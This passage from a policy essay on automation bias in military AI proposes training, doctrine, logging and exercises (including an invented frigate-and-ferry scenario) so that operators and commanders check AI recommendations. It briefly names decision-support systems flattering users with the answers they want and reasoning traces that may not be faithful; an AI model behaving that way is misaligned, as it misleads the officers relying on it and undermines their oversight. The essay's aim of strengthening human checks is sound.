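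In *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, a paper for the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, Shaw argues that military colleges teach more about what AI is than about how it fails. India's joint doctrine dates from 2017 and its land warfare doctrine from 2018, both before the recent growth in military AI. A framework for trustworthy AI followed in 2024, but Shaw objects that it evaluates the software and gives officers in the field no guidance on when to doubt the software.

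### Proposals for operators

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose training operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how decision-support systems fail, for example through false sensor data or a tendency to give users the answers they want. Operators also need to know the tested limits of their own system. Suppose that, in tests, a system correctly identified 95 per cent of vehicles in open country by day and 70 per cent in towns at night, and that nobody had tested it in snow. An analyst could use this information to judge which identifications need more checking. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not help with this, because it applies equally to every recommendation.

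Shaw proposes simulators in which the AI confidently labels a neutral target as hostile and trainees fail if they fire without checking. This fits the evidence that people check more after experiencing failures. But the students in the spacecraft experiment became alert only to the kind of failure they had practised, so a course would need to include targets the AI misses as well as ones it wrongly labels hostile.

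Shaw would also grade operators on how well they detect the system's errors, rather than on how well they use it. That measure alone would reward trainees who reject every recommendation, so an exam should also include sound recommendations, some of them warnings that are dangerous to ignore, and penalise trainees for rejecting them.

CSET recommends official qualifications, with exams, for operators involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units. Certifying units as well as individuals is useful because one operator's exam score is an imprecise measure. An operator who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 per cent, so one exam of that size cannot distinguish a mediocre reviewer from an excellent one. If ten operators together catch 160 of 200, the interval for the unit narrows to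 about 74 to 85 per cent, assuming their results are independent.

An operator who passes the exam well rested and at sea level may do much worse in the Himalayas or at the end of a night shift. Shaw points out that thin air above 14,000 feet, where some Indian soldiers serve, impairs judgment and attention.

### Proposals for commanders

CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use a system, and to prepare to change its settings as conditions change. It is easier to make such decisions before a battle than during one. A commander could write down in advance that staff will stop using a system's recommendations if:

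- it loses a sensor on which it depends
- the fighting moves to terrain or weather in which nobody has tested it
- the supplier changes the underlying model
- reviewers catch too few of the errors that testers have planted

Commanders can realistically switch a system off only if their staff can work without it. Shaw therefore proposes war games in which an enemy has corrupted the shared picture of the battlefield and commanders must fight on with non-digital backups. These games would also preserve some of the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

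Commanders can also give more review time to the more dangerous recommendations. Suppose six analysts each work eight hours a day, for a total of 2,880 minutes. The system produces 200 recommendations a day, and 20 of them concern sites near the enemy's leadership or nuclear forces. If each of those 20 gets an hour, 1,680 minutes remain for the other 180, or a little over nine minutes each. Setting a minimum review time in advance would keep those nine minutes from shrinking if the system produced more recommendations.

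Commanders may still follow bad advice to protect themselves. In India, Shaw writes, a commander who overrides the system and fails may be blamed for ignoring intelligence, while one who follows the system can argue that it showed a valid target. Shaw proposes protecting commanders from liability for reasonable overrides, even those that turn out badly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead propose naming one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.

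The two ideas could conflict, since a nervous officer who knows that one person will take the blame may find it safer to agree with the system. They are compatible if the inquiry judges the officer's reasons as well as the result. An officer who recorded sound reasons would then be protected whether they followed the system's advice or refused it, but one who refused it without looking at the evidence would not.

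### Proposals for political leaders

A head of government should practise asking the questions suggested earlier for a nuclear warning, such as what a percentage means, but does not need to know how a neural network learns. Counts are the easiest way for a briefer to show how the rarity of real attacks affects the chance that an alarm is real. "Out of 140 alarms like this one, about 45 would be real" is harder to misread than a percentage on a screen.

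Leaders learn little from a lecture about mistakes that they expect others to make. In existing role-playing games, officials act as US and Chinese leaders and decide how to use AI. A designer could adapt one by giving the players an AI summary with a hidden fault and seeing whether anyone asks about it. Britain's defence laboratory has also commissioned short stories about future threats, because readers remember stories better than reports. A story can make a danger vivid, but it doesn't show whether the reader would notice it in a real briefing.

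The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, recommended short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes security meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. Such briefings suit leaders who cannot spare two days for a course and give them the information when they need it. The weakness is that the briefings are optional, and the leaders most confident in the system are the most likely to skip them.

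### What the doctrine would contain

Even a well-trained officer may be unable to delay a strike unless doctrine gives them the authority. Taken together, the proposals from several countries would form a doctrine with five main parts.

**Written limits on use.** The doctrine would list the tasks on which each system has passed tests and forbid using it for any other task without a senior officer's approval. For example, staff would need that approval to use a tool approved for recognising ships to predict enemy intent.

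Under one proposal, a named challenger would argue against important machine recommendations. This person would have access to the underlying evidence and authority to delay a decision for a fixed time. The British handbooks offer a model. A challenger too far from the commander will be ignored, and one who depends on the commander for promotion may hold back criticism of the plan. Software could help, and REASON, a US intelligence research programme, is developing AI to find gaps in analysts' reports. But if the challenger uses the same model as the planners, both may miss the same errors.

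Challenging an assessment can escalate a crisis as well as calm it. In 1976, outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength and reached more alarming conclusions, which historians have widely judged to be exaggerated. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office produced alternative intelligence that critics said helped make the case for war. A challenger must also question advice to attack, and should not be chosen by officials who already want a particular answer.

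Before an escalatory step, such as striking a new kind of target or raising the alert level, staff would need a second source of evidence, one that does not rely on the same sensor or software. Shaw proposes a related "disconfirmation check", in which an operator must look for one piece of evidence that contradicts the AI's output before attacking a target beyond visual range. Neither check works when there is too little time, as in Shaw's imagined missile attack, where the crew has nine seconds. For such cases, commanders have to do the checking in advance, by testing the system, loading the right identification codes and deciding when automatic fire is acceptable.

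Logs should record the model's version, the age of the data, the recommendation, the evidence that reviewers opened, the time they took and their reasons. Such a log could settle most of the open questions about the school in Minab. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to preserve their reasoning in readable form. They call for "faithful" traces, since written reasoning would help investigators only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

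**Reports of near misses.** CSET recommends that military units have a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, to record faults and user mistakes and report them to higher authority. The GAO reports that the larger parts of the department have already appointed or hired leads for responsible AI, so the new step would be to put them in units. Staff will report their own errors only if it is safe to do so. US civil aviation encourages such reports by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations.

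### Who would write it

In the United States, the Joint Staff oversees doctrine for operations that involve several services, and each service writes its own doctrine. The chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, which would give them all a common rule.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, so it may not be suited to writing doctrine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to have it partly operating by 1 October 2027 and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. A new unified command also needs authorisation from Congress. Each service will set up its own component, according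 to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army is creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

These commands will probably shape how US forces use drones. There is no sign that anyone has made them responsible for software that advises a headquarters, and an organisation created to speed up adoption would have a reason to favour loose limits. The Joint Staff is better placed to write rules on machine advice, because commanders of every kind of force receive it. The new command could contribute what it learns about drones that send data to the same systems.

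### An exercise: the missile boats and the ferry

A staff could practise these rules in an exercise like this invented one. A frigate is patrolling a disputed strait. At 06.10, eight missile boats leave a rival's naval base 90 kilometres away and head towards the frigate at 70 kilometres an hour. The ship's decision-support system displays "attack: 90 per cent" and recommends disabling the boats before they come within 40 kilometres, the range of their missiles. The two indicators it lists are that the boats left at high speed and that they are keeping radio silence. At 06.20, an instructor playing the defence minister calls and demands a recommendation within ten minutes.

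Only the instructors know that a ferry is sinking nearby and that the boats are going to rescue its passengers. The frigate's radio room logged the ferry's distress call at 06.02, but the decision-support system does not process civilian radio traffic. Both of the system's indicators come from the same drone.

| Question the staff should ask | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| Do the two indicators come from separate sources? | No, one drone supplied both |
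| Has anyone tested the system on this task? | Testers checked how well it recognises vessels, and only simulated its forecasts of attacks |
| What does 90 per cent mean? | The system flags 90 per cent of real attacks in simulation, and also 10 per cent of harmless departures |
| What else could explain the boats' behaviour? | A rescue, which the radio log supports |
| How long can the ship wait? | About 43 minutes from the first alert, or two and a half hours if it withdraws at once at 50 kilometres an hour |
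| How would the other government see a strike? | As an unprovoked attack on a rescue mission |

Knowing what the 90 per cent means, the staff can roughly estimate the chance that the alarm is real, as in the missile-warning examples. If 1 such departure in 20 during a crisis leads to an attack, 1,000 departures produce 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance is about 32 per cent. It would be about 8 per cent if 1 departure in 100 led to an attack, and about 69 per cent if 1 in 5 did. The staff should give the minister this range and say that it depends mostly on a political judgment about the rival. They should then use the remaining time to look for the distress call, because finding it would help more than refining the calculation.

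To pass, a team must meet all of these criteria:

- The staff discover that the indicators share a source and look for independent evidence before anyone recommends firing.
- They explain correctly to the minister what the 90 per cent means.
- The challenger offers another explanation and an option that the system did not list, such as withdrawing or calling the rival's coastguard.
- The commander readies the ship's defences and decides what would justify firing, for instance a boat locking its targeting radar on to the frigate.
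- The log records the reasons for the decision.

A team fails if it attacks on the system's assessment alone, or if it dismisses the warning and lets the boats come within range without preparing. A commander who holds fire only because a weapon has jammed also fails, even though nobody dies.

Instructors should also run versions in which the boats do intend to attack and the independent evidence confirms it. Otherwise, trainees will learn that the machine is always wrong. With two real attacks and two false alarms in random order, a team that always refuses the advice gets only two right, and a team that guesses gets all four right about once in 16 attempts. The instructors should tell trainees afterwards that the exercise contained far more errors than they will see at work, so that they do not distrust a good system.

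An armed force could test whether the exercise works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its headquarters. Six months later, testers could plant errors in the normal work of both halves and compare how many each caught and how much sound advice each refused. The West Point comparison could not provide this evidence.

### Objections and replies

Senior leaders have little time for training, and an elected leader may take office during a crisis, so training should take less of their time. Governments can add a flawed AI assessment to the crisis exercises they already hold without needing an extra day. But safeguards should also work with a leader who has never attended an exercise. If doctrine requires an adviser to explain where a warning came from before presenting any options, the leader will hear the explanation without having to know to ask for it.

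Skills also fade, and refresher training for everyone would take a lot of working time. Two half-day exercises a year for each of Maven's 100,000 users would add up to about 800,000 hours, equal to 400 people working full time. A force could instead concentrate on the people who review targets or advise on escalation, and use planted errors as practice during ordinary work. It would also have to keep trained people in their jobs longer. The Army improved its Patriot courses after 2003, but soldiers still moved on before they became proficient.

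A harder problem is that models change faster than training courses. At the end of August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The White House memorandum orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly, so what an operator learned about one model's weaknesses may soon be out of date. Some lessons last longer, such as tracing a claim to its source or asking what a percentage means. The rest could be tied to a specific model version. After a major update, testers would repeat a standard set of cases, and operators would learn the new limits before using the system for lethal decisions. Urgent security fixes could not wait for these tests, but a commander could suspend the riskiest uses until the tests were finished.

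Training can also become an excuse for a bad system. After a mistaken strike, a ministry can say that the operator had completed the course, even if the display was unreadable or the workload unreasonable. This is a real danger, particularly since better training has produced only partial improvements in experiments. But exam results can also be evidence against a system. If nine out of ten qualified operators accept the same false target, more training is unlikely to fix the problem, and the designers should change what the screen shows. CSET recommends sharing units' performance figures with data scientists and testers. To protect operators, someone outside the programme that bought the system must also see the figures and have the power to withdraw the system.
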